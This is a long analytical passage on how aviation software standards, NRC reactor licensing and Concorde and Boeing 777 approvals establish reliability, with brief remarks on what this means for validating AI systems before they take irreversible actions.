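### Why the standard gives no failure rate

DO-178C contains no way of calculating a failure rate, so Level A approval does not show that software has met the usual target for catastrophic failures, which is less than one in a billion flight hours. The FAA describes the target as meaning that no such failure should be expected during the whole life of all aircraft of one type.

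Most DO-178C objectives concern documents and code that people examine without running the program. Rushby and colleagues explain that a fault is a mistake in the software, whereas a failure happens when the software runs. Reviews can find faults, but developers of critical software hope the final checks find none, and a fault found that late would cast doubt on all the earlier work. Successful checks therefore provide no failures from which to estimate a rate. They give assessors reason to believe that faults are rare, and the assessors infer that failures will be rare too.

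The strength of that inference is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini found no evidence that following the practices recommended for a given level of reliability achieves that level, and they noted that a good process sometimes produces very unreliable software. They still thought a bad process was unlikely to produce good software.

Leaving out the software's failure probability can also mislead engineers about the rest of the aircraft. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, imagines a system in which software and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has no backup. The mechanical part fails with probability 1 in 100 and the third part with probability 1 in 100,000. Engineers commonly enter an implausibly tiny failure rate for the software, which makes the third part look like the main danger. If they could justify only 1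 in 100 for the software, the chance of both it and its backup failing would be 1 in 10,000, assuming the failures are independent. That is ten times the risk from the third part, so engineers who worked on improving the third part would have been addressing the smaller risk.

### Butler and Finelli's calculations

The obvious way to get a failure rate is to run the software and count failures. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long this would take. If testers run several copies and replace any that fail, the expected test time is

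D = μ × r / n

where μ is the average time one copy runs before failing, r is the number of failures the testers wait for, and n is the number of copies.

The target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, so the mean time to failure, μ, is about ten billion hours. The shortest test that produces any failure data stops at the first failure, so the number of failures observed, r, is 1.

| Copies on test | Expected test time |
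|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a test that ends at the first failure leaves a large chance of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. However, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions is a target ten times stricter than the usual one failure in a billion hours. At the usual target rate, one copy of the software would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. Showing with 99% confidence that the software met that target would take one copy about 525,000 years of running without a failure.

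Testing more copies at once shortens the calendar time proportionally but doesn't reduce the total running time. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. That limit might not apply to AI models, which are cheap to copy.

Another approach, called a reliability growth model, is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They fitted a curve and found that 23 faults would have to be fixed before the predicted failure rate met the target. The last of those faults would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume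 that the curve holds far beyond the data, which nobody could check without a test of similar length.

They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is hard to establish. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing by testing that shared failures are rare enough to meet the target takes as long as testing the whole system. A developer who uses one AI model to check another has a similar problem if both were trained on much the same data.

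Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested quickly. Their formula for fast testing is D = RKt/P, where D is the expected test time, R is the time each test takes, K is how often the system receives an input in service, t is the length of a mission and P is the acceptable chance of failure during it. A flight-control computer receives about ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission, while a system that receives one input a month has hardly any. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for the flight-control computer, almost 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, 1.3 years at one a day and 16 days at one a month.

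The paper warns that this exception is less promising than it looks, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and testers also have to decide whether every answer was right. Still, the exception matters for an AI that takes a single irreversible action, because its developer needs a low chance of failure on one occasion, not over billions of hours. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure were acceptable, Littlewood and Wright's 4,602 successful trials would be enough, and a developer might run them in days. But in the reactor case, both sides accepted that the owner's simulator produced realistic demands and that testers could tell whether the software had responded correctly. An AI developer would have to establish both for an action that nobody has ever taken, and the formula doesn't include the time that would take.

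### The Bayesian reply

Butler and Finelli treated the software as a black box and gave no credit for how carefully its developers had worked. Rushby and colleagues reply that this credit can make up for most of the missing test time. They start with the probability p that the software has no fault that could cause a serious failure. If it does have one, it fails on any given flight with probability q. The chance that it completes n flights without failing is then

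p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first doesn't, because perfect software never fails. If assessors are 99% sure that the software is perfect, they can be at least 99% sure that it will run without failing for the whole life of the fleet.

Because the software may be faulty, assessors also need to see it operate for some time without failure. They don't know how often it would fail if it were faulty, but Strigini and his colleague Andrey Povyakalo found the assumption about that rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that the software is perfect, and it completes 1,000 test flights without failure. Even on the most pessimistic assumption, it has about a 93% chance of completing the next 9,000 without failure. Littlewood and Wright instead began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, which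 gives no special weight to perfection. On that assumption, the chance after the same 1,000 flights would be only about 10%.

A flight-test programme provides roughly a thousand flights, while one aircraft type may make a billion in its lifetime. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. As a rule of thumb, past flights can support a total about ten times as large, so six such steps would lead from a thousand flights to a billion. Rushby and colleagues call this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in commercial aviation.

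If they are right, certification depends on early passengers for part of its evidence. It also depends on a serious fault appearing while the fleet is still small, which may not happen. The 737 MAX passed two six-month periods in service before its first crash. Like fatigue testing, this approach can't help with an action that happens only once.

The whole argument depends on p, for which Rushby and colleagues had no measured value in 2014. They proposed either asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail from the faults those objectives target, or counting how many such systems had run for years without failing. They conceded that both methods had weaknesses. The first depends on expert opinion, and the second on operating history from software that other teams built in a similar way, so the prior relies on evidence that a new technology mostly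 lacks.

It also helps if the software is simple. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines a reactor protection system simple enough that it might have no faults, but whose tests may not be independent. Unless the software could be fault-free, a very long run of successful tests can eventually undermine confidence in it, because it becomes more likely that the tests were all checking the same thing. AI developers who run thousands of similar evaluations should probably worry about this too.

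No one could justify a high p for current frontier models, because users keep finding mistakes in them. With p near zero, only the formula's second term remains, and the developer again needs Butler and Finelli's test times. The reply could still help a developer who defined failure very narrowly, for instance as a deliberate attempt to cause a catastrophe, but the developer would need good grounds for thinking that the model would never make such an attempt.

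### The accident record

People often defend DO-178C by pointing out that no airliner has crashed because of software certified under it. In 2012, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error, and he took this as strong evidence that the previous edition had worked. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, repeat the claim for the standard in general and use it to argue that regulators could set measurable safety thresholds for AI. They cite another source for the claim and do not test it themselves.

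The record is impressive, and Holloway credits software-based warning systems with nearly eliminating accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. But even a perfect record must be very long to demonstrate a very low failure rate. By the mid-2010s, the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. If its software had never failed dangerously in any of them, that would show with 99% confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 13 million flights. Littlewood and Strigini cite a tentative analysis of FAA records on avionics software whose failures had led the agency to order corrections. It estimated that this software failed between once in 10 million hours and once in 100 million. Most such failures don't destroy an aircraft, so these rates don't show whether the software met the billion-hour target for catastrophes.

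The claim also depends on what counts as a software failure. In Rushby's analysis for SRI International, software fails when it violates its requirements. By that definition MCAS did not fail, because it moved the tail as Boeing had specified, and neither crash counts against the standard. Similarly, in 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, killing two people, after its software delayed the main braking aids for several seconds because the aircraft did not yet meet the specified conditions for being on the ground. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but they also found that the design had limited the crew's ability to brake.

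Littlewood and Strigini argue that it makes more sense to define failure by its effect on the user. By that definition, the common claim is false, because software contributed to both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The narrower claim that developers who follow the standard rarely make fatal mistakes in implementing the requirements they receive holds up much better. That is an achievement, but it offers little reassurance about an AI system whose developers can't write down in full what it should do.

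## Reactor licensing from the AP1000 to Kemmerer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually has to judge a new reactor design before anyone has run one. An aircraft manufacturer can fly complete test aircraft for thousands of hours, but a reactor company normally has no full-size plant to test and relies on calculations and on tests of components and scale models. This makes reactors a closer parallel than airliners to an AI action that nobody can rehearse. Published review times for reactors run from under a year to about nine years. Much of the difference depends on which approval the company wanted and the date from which the review time is counted.

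### Approvals and clocks

NRC staff do the technical reviews, and up to five commissioners make the main decisions. A company can seek four main approvals:

- a design certification, which settles the safety of a design apart from any site and has the force of a federal rule;
- a standard design approval, in which the staff accept a design without a rule, so the commissioners may revisit it later;
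- a construction permit, which lets a company build a plant on one site;
- an operating licence, which lets the company load fuel and run the plant.

The older route has two steps, a construction permit and then an operating licence. Since 1989 the NRC has also been able to certify a design once and then give each buyer a combined licence to build and run it.

These approvals require very different amounts of evidence. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*, a certification needs enough detail for the staff to reach a final conclusion on every safety question about the design, while a construction permit needs less. In March 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit to TerraPower for its Kemmerer plant in Wyoming. The NRC's *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit* (2026) records a finding of reasonable assurance that safety questions "will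 be satisfactorily resolved by the completion of construction".

NuScale Power's US600, a small reactor in which cooling water circulates without pumps, illustrates the stages of a certification. NuScale applied to certify the design in January 2017. Most of the dates for this case come from the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*.

| Stage | Finished |
|---|---|
| Acceptance: staff check that the application is complete enough to review | March 2017 |
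| Staff write a preliminary evaluation and send NuScale requests for information | April 2018 |
| Staff list the open items, and an advisory committee reviews their work | July 2019 |
| Staff write an evaluation with no open items | December 2019 |
| The advisory committee reviews the new evaluation | July 2020 |
| Staff issue the final safety evaluation | August 2020 |
| The NRC certifies the design by rule | January 2023 |

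The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts. Rulemaking, the last stage, lets the public comment and makes the certification binding in later cases, but it probably adds little technical evidence.

The NRC had planned 42 months for the staff's review of NuScale's design, and the staff took 41. The certification took six years from application to rule. Someone estimating how long it takes to check a reactor could correctly quote either figure, but neither includes the work before the application, when companies explain the design to the staff and try to settle the hardest questions. In July 2012, four and a half years before it applied, NuScale sent the NRC an analysis of where its design departed from the usual ways of complying.

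A construction permit requires a hearing instead of rulemaking, and the commissioners must hold it even if nobody objects. They don't repeat the staff's review of the reactor. In the Kemmerer case, the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* describes their task as deciding whether that review was sufficient.

### The AP1000 and other certifications

The AP1000 is a large water-cooled reactor from Westinghouse that relies on gravity and other natural forces, not electric pumps, to cool the core in an emergency. The table compares its certification with others. The first column of figures gives the time from acceptance to the final safety evaluation, and the second gives the time from application to the certification rule.

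| Design | Staff safety review | Application to rule |
|---|---|---|
| AP600 | 69 months | 90 months (June 1992 to December 1999) |
| AP1000 | 27 months | 46 months (March 2002 to January 2006) |
| AP1000 amendment | 43 months | 55 months (May 2007 to December 2011) |
| ESBWR | 63 months | 109 months (August 2005 to September 2014) |
| NuScale US600 | 41 months | 72 months (January 2017 to January 2023) |
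| U.S. EPR | Suspended after 84 months | No certification (applied December 2007) |
| US-APWR | Slowed after 68 months, later suspended | No certification (applied December 2007) |

The AP1000's 46 months is the shortest total, but the design is an enlarged version of Westinghouse's AP600, the first reactor with passive cooling that the NRC reviewed. During the AP600 review, NRC staff had to settle new policy questions, such as how to treat backup equipment that the safety case didn't depend on. The AP1000 review reused many of those conclusions and, where possible, the same reviewers. Thirteen and a half years passed between the first AP600 application and the AP1000 certification.

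The AP1000 design was also incomplete when it was certified. Westinghouse applied to amend it sixteen months later, and the amendment took nine months longer than the original certification. The company wanted to fill in details that the first certification had left for later and to extend the design from hard-rock sites to soft soil. A newer rule also required it to assess the effects of an aircraft crash. Meanwhile, builders in China, already working on AP1000s, found more changes the design needed, and NRC staff were reviewing several US buyers' applications.

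Changes continued during construction at Vogtle in Georgia, where the first US AP1000 entered service in July 2023, more than 21 years after Westinghouse applied. In a staff paper on large reactors, the NRC (2026) still expected a further amendment to bring the certified design into line with the reactors as built at Vogtle. AI developers release new versions much more often, so if reviewing a model took as long as reviewing the AP1000, the developer would have replaced the model long before approval.

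The NRC's forecasts were too optimistic. A 2001 plan allowed 42 to 60 months from application to rule, and a 2007 plan allowed about 43. The 2007 plan assumed good applications, answers from applicants within 30 days, and no interruptions from budget or legal problems. This is close to what Kahneman calls the inside view. The ESBWR, a GE-Hitachi design that is also passively cooled, took 109 months. The NRC changed its rules and its reviewers partway through, GE-Hitachi changed the design to suit buyers, and problems with a steam component in operating reactors led to a new question in 2011. By 2016 the staff were allowing 42 months for the safety review alone.

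### Applications that never finished

The U.S. EPR was the American version of a large reactor by the French company AREVA. The hardest part of the NRC's review was the digital systems that monitor the reactor and start its safety equipment. AREVA had to show that a fault in one part of these systems would not disable the others. In July 2013, more than five years into the review, NRC staff told AREVA that it had not shown this and that the design was more complex than it needed to be. Regulators in other countries had raised similar problems. The case is relevant to AI validation because software is the part of a reactor that most resembles AI.

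AREVA also kept revising chapters of its safety report after the staff had reviewed them, so the staff had to recheck their conclusions. In February 2015, after running into budget problems, the company asked the NRC to suspend the review.

The NRC initially assigned too few reviewers to Mitsubishi's US-APWR. Mitsubishi then changed its method for calculating the effects of earthquakes, and 116 of the 163 technical reports it had submitted by 2016 came after the first year of the review. In late 2013 it asked the NRC to slow the review because it needed its engineers to help restart Japanese reactors after the Fukushima accident. Both applications were still on hold in early 2025, according to the NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors*.

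The NRC had not found either reactor unsafe, but averages of completed reviews leave both out. The five new designs that the NRC certified before 2015 took about 88 months on average. AREVA had waited 86 months for certification of the EPR when it gave up, and a completed review would have raised that average. GE also withdrew an earlier design, so the NRC certified seven of the ten new designs that companies submitted. That is a better success rate than in Kahneman's textbook example, but a forecaster should still allow for a substantial chance that a review will never finish.

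### Reactor codes and scale models

A large part of the technical case for a water-cooled reactor is showing that water will keep reaching the core after something breaks. Engineers analyze this with thermal-hydraulic codes, programs that divide the plant into many small volumes and calculate how water, steam and heat move between them over time. The codes use equations that conserve mass, momentum and energy, plus formulas fitted to experiments for effects those equations don't capture, such as how much water fast-moving steam carries with it.

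They then check the code against a scale model, which does not behave in the same way as the full-size reactor. In a cooling circuit driven by gravity, the speed of the water rises roughly with the square root of the height. In a quarter-height model, the water moves at half the speed over a quarter of the distance, so events take half as long. Engineers can correct for that, but other effects are harder to correct, such as heat lost through the walls, because a small model has more wall area for each litre of water.

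Tests at different scales help separate these effects. Oregon State University built a quarter-height model of the AP600, and a Japanese laboratory ran tests for the NRC in a full-height one. If one code predicts the results at several scales, engineers have reason to trust it for the real plant. The AP600 needed more of this independent testing than the two designs the NRC had certified before it. Before Westinghouse applied to certify the AP1000, NRC staff spent several months working out which AP600 tests and codes would still be valid for a larger reactor.

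AI developers also test small models to learn about large ones. But they have no rule like the square-root rule that applies to dangerous behaviour, so they can't say which results from a small model will hold in a large one.

The evidence also has to be ready in time. When NuScale applied, it had not finished testing the valves of the US600's emergency cooling system. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022), the tests led to numerous changes to the valve system during the review, and both sides spent far more time on it than they had expected. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues in all. So some of the 41 months was development time, as it was for the 777-9.

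### Risk assessment and a small fault tree

The codes calculate what happens after a given failure, while probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often such failures will happen. Engineers start with an event such as a broken pipe, list the systems that should respond, and draw a fault tree for each system showing which combinations of smaller failures would disable it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a backup cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and that both send water through the same valve:

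- **Water does not reach the core** if either of these happens:
  - the valve stays shut (1 chance in 10,000);
  - both pumps fail:
    - pump A fails (1 chance in 100);
    - pump B fails (1 chance in 100).

If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the chance that the valve fails gives about 2 in 10,000. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, this route should lead to a damaged core about once in five million years. Engineers add up all the routes they have found and compare the total with the NRC's benchmark of less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operating a reactor.

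The answer depends heavily on whether the pumps fail independently. Suppose that 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both, such as the same mistake by a maintenance crew. The chance of losing both pumps to a shared cause is then 5% of 1 in 100, or 5 in 10,000. This raises the system's total chance of failure to about 7 in 10,000, roughly three and a half times the first estimate. Adding a third identical pump would barely help. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed the same weakness in independently written programs.

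This method can produce an estimate for a reactor that has never run, because pumps and valves have long operating histories in other plants. That is an advantage over treating the whole system as a black box, as Butler and Finelli did with software. Nobody has yet found a way to divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. The reactor estimates are still uncertain, and even the worldwide accident record is only a rough check on them.

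A fault tree also includes only the failures that somebody has thought of. NuScale had to change its design because of a possible failure that came up during the review. Boron in the cooling water limits the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. When the emergency system operated, water could boil, leaving most of its boron behind, and condense elsewhere. If enough of this diluted water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction might restart. Experts found this problem by working through the physics before anyone had built the plant, whereas nobody recognised the danger of MCAS in time.

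### Reactors that don't use water

Kemmerer's reactor, the Natrium, uses liquid sodium to carry heat away from the core. The NRC wrote many of its rules with water-cooled reactors in mind, and some don't fit the Natrium. POWER Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the staff granted four exemptions. They concerned the required analysis of emergency cooling, a more highly enriched fuel, the way TerraPower classified equipment by its importance to safety, and a financial requirement.

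Using sodium as the coolant changes the hazards as well as the rules. Sodium stays liquid without high pressure, so a leak would not scatter radioactive material with the force of escaping steam. But it burns in air and reacts violently with water. TerraPower based its safety case on a newer method that gives probabilistic risk assessment a much larger role, including in choosing which accidents the plant must withstand. This method lets the NRC review designs that its older rules were not written to cover. It probably also makes the review more dependent on risk estimates for equipment with less operating history.

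Long Mott, a plant that the chemical company Dow may build in Texas, would also use a coolant other than water. Its four Xe-100 reactors, designed by X-energy, would be cooled by gas. Each tiny fuel particle has a coating that should hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. X-energy therefore expects an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for conventional reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The coating serves much of the purpose of a containment building, so the safety case depends on how consistently a factory can make an enormous number of particles.

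The NRC issued construction permits for both plants in 2026, and for a water-cooled reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee.

| Plant | Coolant | Application | Staff safety evaluation | Permit | Application to permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer | Sodium | March 2024 | December 2025 | March 2026 | 23 months |
| Long Mott | Gas | March 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 | 19 months |
| Clinch River | Water | May 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 16 months |

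The 18 months usually quoted for Kemmerer's permit covers the time from the start of the formal review to the staff's evaluation. The 14 months quoted for Clinch River also includes the time from that evaluation to the permit. Measured only to the staff's evaluation, Clinch River took about 11 months.

Clinch River had several advantages. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) explains that its reactor builds on the ESBWR, which the NRC had already certified. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which plans to build it, had also held a permit for the site since 2019, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). Three cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from water cooling.

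The NRC took less time to reach its decision on the sodium-cooled Kemmerer reactor than on the AP1000, but the commissioners stressed that the Kemmerer decision "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower still has to submit a final safety report on the plant as built, and the NRC must approve it before TerraPower can load fuel. TerraPower expects to finish construction in February 2031. On 2 December 2026 it was still in discussions ahead of its operating licence application, according to the NRC's *Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request* (2026).

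An operating licence is therefore the better parallel for trusting an AI with an irreversible action. The NRC can leave some questions open at the construction stage because a plant without fuel can't melt down. An AI developer can safely leave fewer questions open, because a model can act as soon as it exists, including during testing.

A permit doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. TerraPower began building the Kemmerer reactor in April 2026 (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). The project's lead contractor left in September, but TerraPower kept its target of entering service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott, and the Tennessee Valley Authority has not announced a construction date for Clinch River.

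### How the NRC shortened its reviews

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut the hourly fees that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors and required the agency to update its mission to include efficiency. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months and licence renewals to 12. The NRC adopted those limits in its schedules the same month.

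A deadline doesn't explain how anyone meets it. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* describes several changes, and they save time in different ways:

- **Earlier drafting.** Staff write draft safety evaluations near the start of a review, which should show sooner what information is missing. For Kemmerer, a core team of reviewers also examined TerraPower's documents directly in audits, a method that can replace some rounds of written questions.
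- **Narrower committee review.** The advisory committee now concentrates on novel and noteworthy issues. It had already held fewer meetings on the less risky parts of the NuScale design.
- **Reuse.** Kairos Power's second Hermes test reactor took 10 months to review, compared with 18 for the first, partly because the staff reused earlier environmental findings.
- **AI tools.** Staff use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents, and by December 2025 they were trying another AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant.

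Reuse probably has the best record of these. It helps explain why the AP1000 took half as long as the AP600, and it may have helped NuScale's second design, a more powerful version of the first. The staff planned to review the second design in 24 months and finished in 22. But those 22 months included no rulemaking, because NuScale sought a standard design approval.

TerraPower also shortened its review by giving the NRC less to check. It placed the turbines and heat storage in a separate part of the plant and argued that a failure there would not affect the reactor. The NRC accepted this and concentrated on the nuclear part. An AI developer could try to shorten validation similarly by limiting what a model can access, but it would have to show that the limits hold.

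In March 2026 the NRC also proposed rules that would settle contested hearings within a few months. At Long Mott, a licensing board had granted a hearing to San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, a local environmental group, and Dow's subsidiary appealed, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*. Shorter hearings save calendar time without affecting the staff's technical work, but they may give outsiders less time to find something the staff missed.

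### The dispute over Kemmerer

The NRC originally planned to finish its review of Kemmerer in August 2026, after 27 months. The review took nine months less than planned, and people disagree about what work would have filled that time.

Adam Stein directs nuclear innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. He argues that the review became more efficient while remaining rigorous, and points out that the NRC did this without major changes to its regulations. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, also called the review rigorous and independent.

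The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* argues that NRC staff curtailed their review under pressure from Congress and the White House. Common Dreams quotes Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the group, as saying that the staff could only have done this by "sweeping difficult safety issues under the rug". In Beyond Nuclear's *NRC buckles to White House and licenses dangerous TerraPower reactor*, Lyman also warns that the reactor could surge rapidly in power and that it lacks a real containment.

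The timing gives each side some support. The staff finished a draft evaluation a month early and, in February 2025, moved their target up two months to June 2026. That was three months before the executive order, so the order can't explain the first cut. *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (Nuclear News, 2025) reported the second cut, to the end of 2025. It came after the order, so most of the saving came when the staff had a deadline from the president.

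The NRC's figures on effort are more informative. The review took a third less time than planned but came in only 11% under budget, so the NRC must have spent about a third more per month, on average, than it had planned. This suggests that the NRC saved most of the time by working faster or in parallel, not by leaving work out, which favours Stein's view. But the NRC's own estimate may have been too high, and a budget can't show whether reviewers stopped pressing TerraPower on the hardest questions.

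Lyman's view is also harder to rule out for a construction permit than it would be for a certification, because the NRC is allowed to leave safety questions until TerraPower applies to operate the plant. By then, much or all of it may be built, and a change that would have required new drawings in 2025 could require tearing out steel and concrete.

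## Concorde and the Boeing 777: can testing replace years of service?

In principle, reactor and aircraft regulators judge a new design in much the same way, by testing its parts and calculating how the whole will behave. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that this method can't show that either technology is as safe as its regulator requires. He thinks airliners are safe because airlines have flown very similar aircraft for decades, and that reactors have no comparable record. If he is right, a better test programme can't replace years of service. But in 1995 the FAA relied on a programme designed to replace those years when it approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to three hours from an airport before it had carried a paying passenger.

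### Downer's argument

Engineers usually learn how reliable a product is from its past use. An army knows how often a rifle jams because soldiers have used thousands of them. Such a record is reliable only while conditions stay the same, and Downer notes that Vietnam's humidity helped undermine much of the US infantry's data on its rifles. Regulators can't wait for a record of crashes or meltdowns, so they have to predict reliability before anyone uses the design.

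Testing alone can't supply the prediction because it would take far too long, as Butler and Finelli showed. Engineers therefore add redundancy, which means spare parts that take over when others fail. They test the parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities to estimate the chance that all of them fail, as reactor engineers do with backup pumps.

Downer objects that both steps depend on how closely the test or the model matches reality. Engineers must decide which of the endless possible differences matter, and nobody can check that their list is complete. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. It does little harm in most engineering, where a safety margin can absorb a small error. But a claim about a billion hours leaves almost no room for error, because an overlooked event could disprove it by happening only a few times in that period. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug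 Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes a "march of nines," in which going from 99.99% to 99.999% reliability means anticipating events that are ten times rarer.

*Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes a dispute over the test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but the dispute was about how fast the birds should go. The FAA chose 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing, although aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. The agency argued that the slower speed was harder on the engine because each blade would cut a heavier slice of bird at the worst angle. A pilots' union doubted this. Multiplying the engines' failure probabilities together has similar problems, since one flock can hit both engines.

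Airliners are extremely safe, although by this reasoning nobody should be able to predict that one will meet the required standard, or even to design one that does. Downer cites a 1998 calculation that someone taking one random flight a day would need 19,000 years to have a better than even chance of dying in a crash. Faulty aircraft cause only a small share of crashes. Of the 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose causes investigators identified, they attributed only 12.5% to the aircraft's design or systems.

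Downer says service records can confirm even the billion-hour predictions. That is probably too strong, because the A320 family's 62 million flights add up to far less than a billion hours. Combining the records of many aircraft types would give a longer total, but that total would be valid evidence only if the types are similar enough to count together.

Downer attributes the safety record to the industry's habit of learning from failures, which he calls recursive practice. Airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so rare faults appear that no test would have revealed. Investigators then study the causes thoroughly, and manufacturers correct the design. For example, two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s because cracks had started at the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had failed to reveal this weakness. Airliners now have rounded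 windows.

The lessons are often very specific, so they stay useful only if the next aircraft resembles the last. This is why Downer thinks design stability matters so much. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before relying on them in airliners, although both promised to save weight and fuel. When a design changes little, regulators can review the older aircraft's record, check that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable.

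Keeping a design stable gives engineers fewer changes to assess, but they can still misjudge which ones could do harm. Downer concedes that regulators could never define exactly what counts as a light modification. The 737 MAX shared most of its design with aircraft that had flown safely for decades, and one of the differences caused both crashes.

### Concorde and the reactor record

Concorde had no close predecessors. It cruised at 1,354 mph, more than twice as fast as today's airliners. That speed required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. The wing made the aircraft land at such a steep angle that its nose had to move out of the way for the pilots to see the runway. Lessons from ordinary airliners therefore applied to much less of the design.

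Only 14 Concordes entered service. Downer puts their total at about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. He concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it. He adds that its engines shared housings, which the rules forbid on other airliners, and that this contributed to the crash.

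One crash is too little evidence to estimate a crash rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with anything from one crash in about 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. Concorde better illustrates how little a short record can show, even for an aircraft that flew for 24 years before its accident and that many people remember as very safe. Even 50,000 flights without a crash would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that crashes happened less than once in about 17,000 flights.

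Reactors have a similar problem. About 400 were operating before the Fukushima accident in 2011, and they differed in coolant, generation and adaptations to their sites. Downer says that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, the record would be ten times too short to show the reliability that regulators require. The gap is smaller under the NRC's benchmark of less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Sixty accident-free years from 400 reactors would show, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one in 8,000 reactor-years.

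However, reactors have operated long enough for their actual record to look bad. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, roughly three to eight times the NRC's benchmark rate. The range is wide partly because analysts disagree about whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three.

After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts often replied that other plants had different designs. That may be true, but Downer points out that if accidents at older reactors aren't evidence about a new one, those reactors' accident-free years aren't either. Reactor engineers do have operating histories for individual pumps and valves, but they still have to calculate the whole plant's reliability from that of its parts, and Downer distrusts that calculation.

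### The 60-minute rule

The Boeing 777 is a test case for whether a manufacturer can do without a service record. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine, it has to reach an airport on the other one. US rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed, unless the FAA allowed more. The industry calls flights beyond the 60-minute limit ETOPS. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency first allowed 75 minutes, in the Caribbean in 1977. It raised the maximum to 120 minutes in 1985, so that airlines could fly twins between the United States and Europe, and to 180 minutes in 1988.

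Airlines needed service experience to qualify for the longer limits. Each combination of airframe and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, and the FAA examined the cause of every engine shutdown in flight. The 120-minute limit allowed at most about one shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours. The 180-minute limit allowed at most one per 50,000, and airlines normally had to operate under the 120-minute limit for a year first.

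The stricter limit more than makes up for the longer diversion. Suppose one engine fails at the farthest point from an airport. If engines shut down once every 20,000 hours, the other engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a two-hour diversion. If they shut down once every 50,000 hours, it has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. These figures assume that the engines fail independently, so the FAA also limits doing the same maintenance job on both at once, in case a mechanic makes the same mistake twice.

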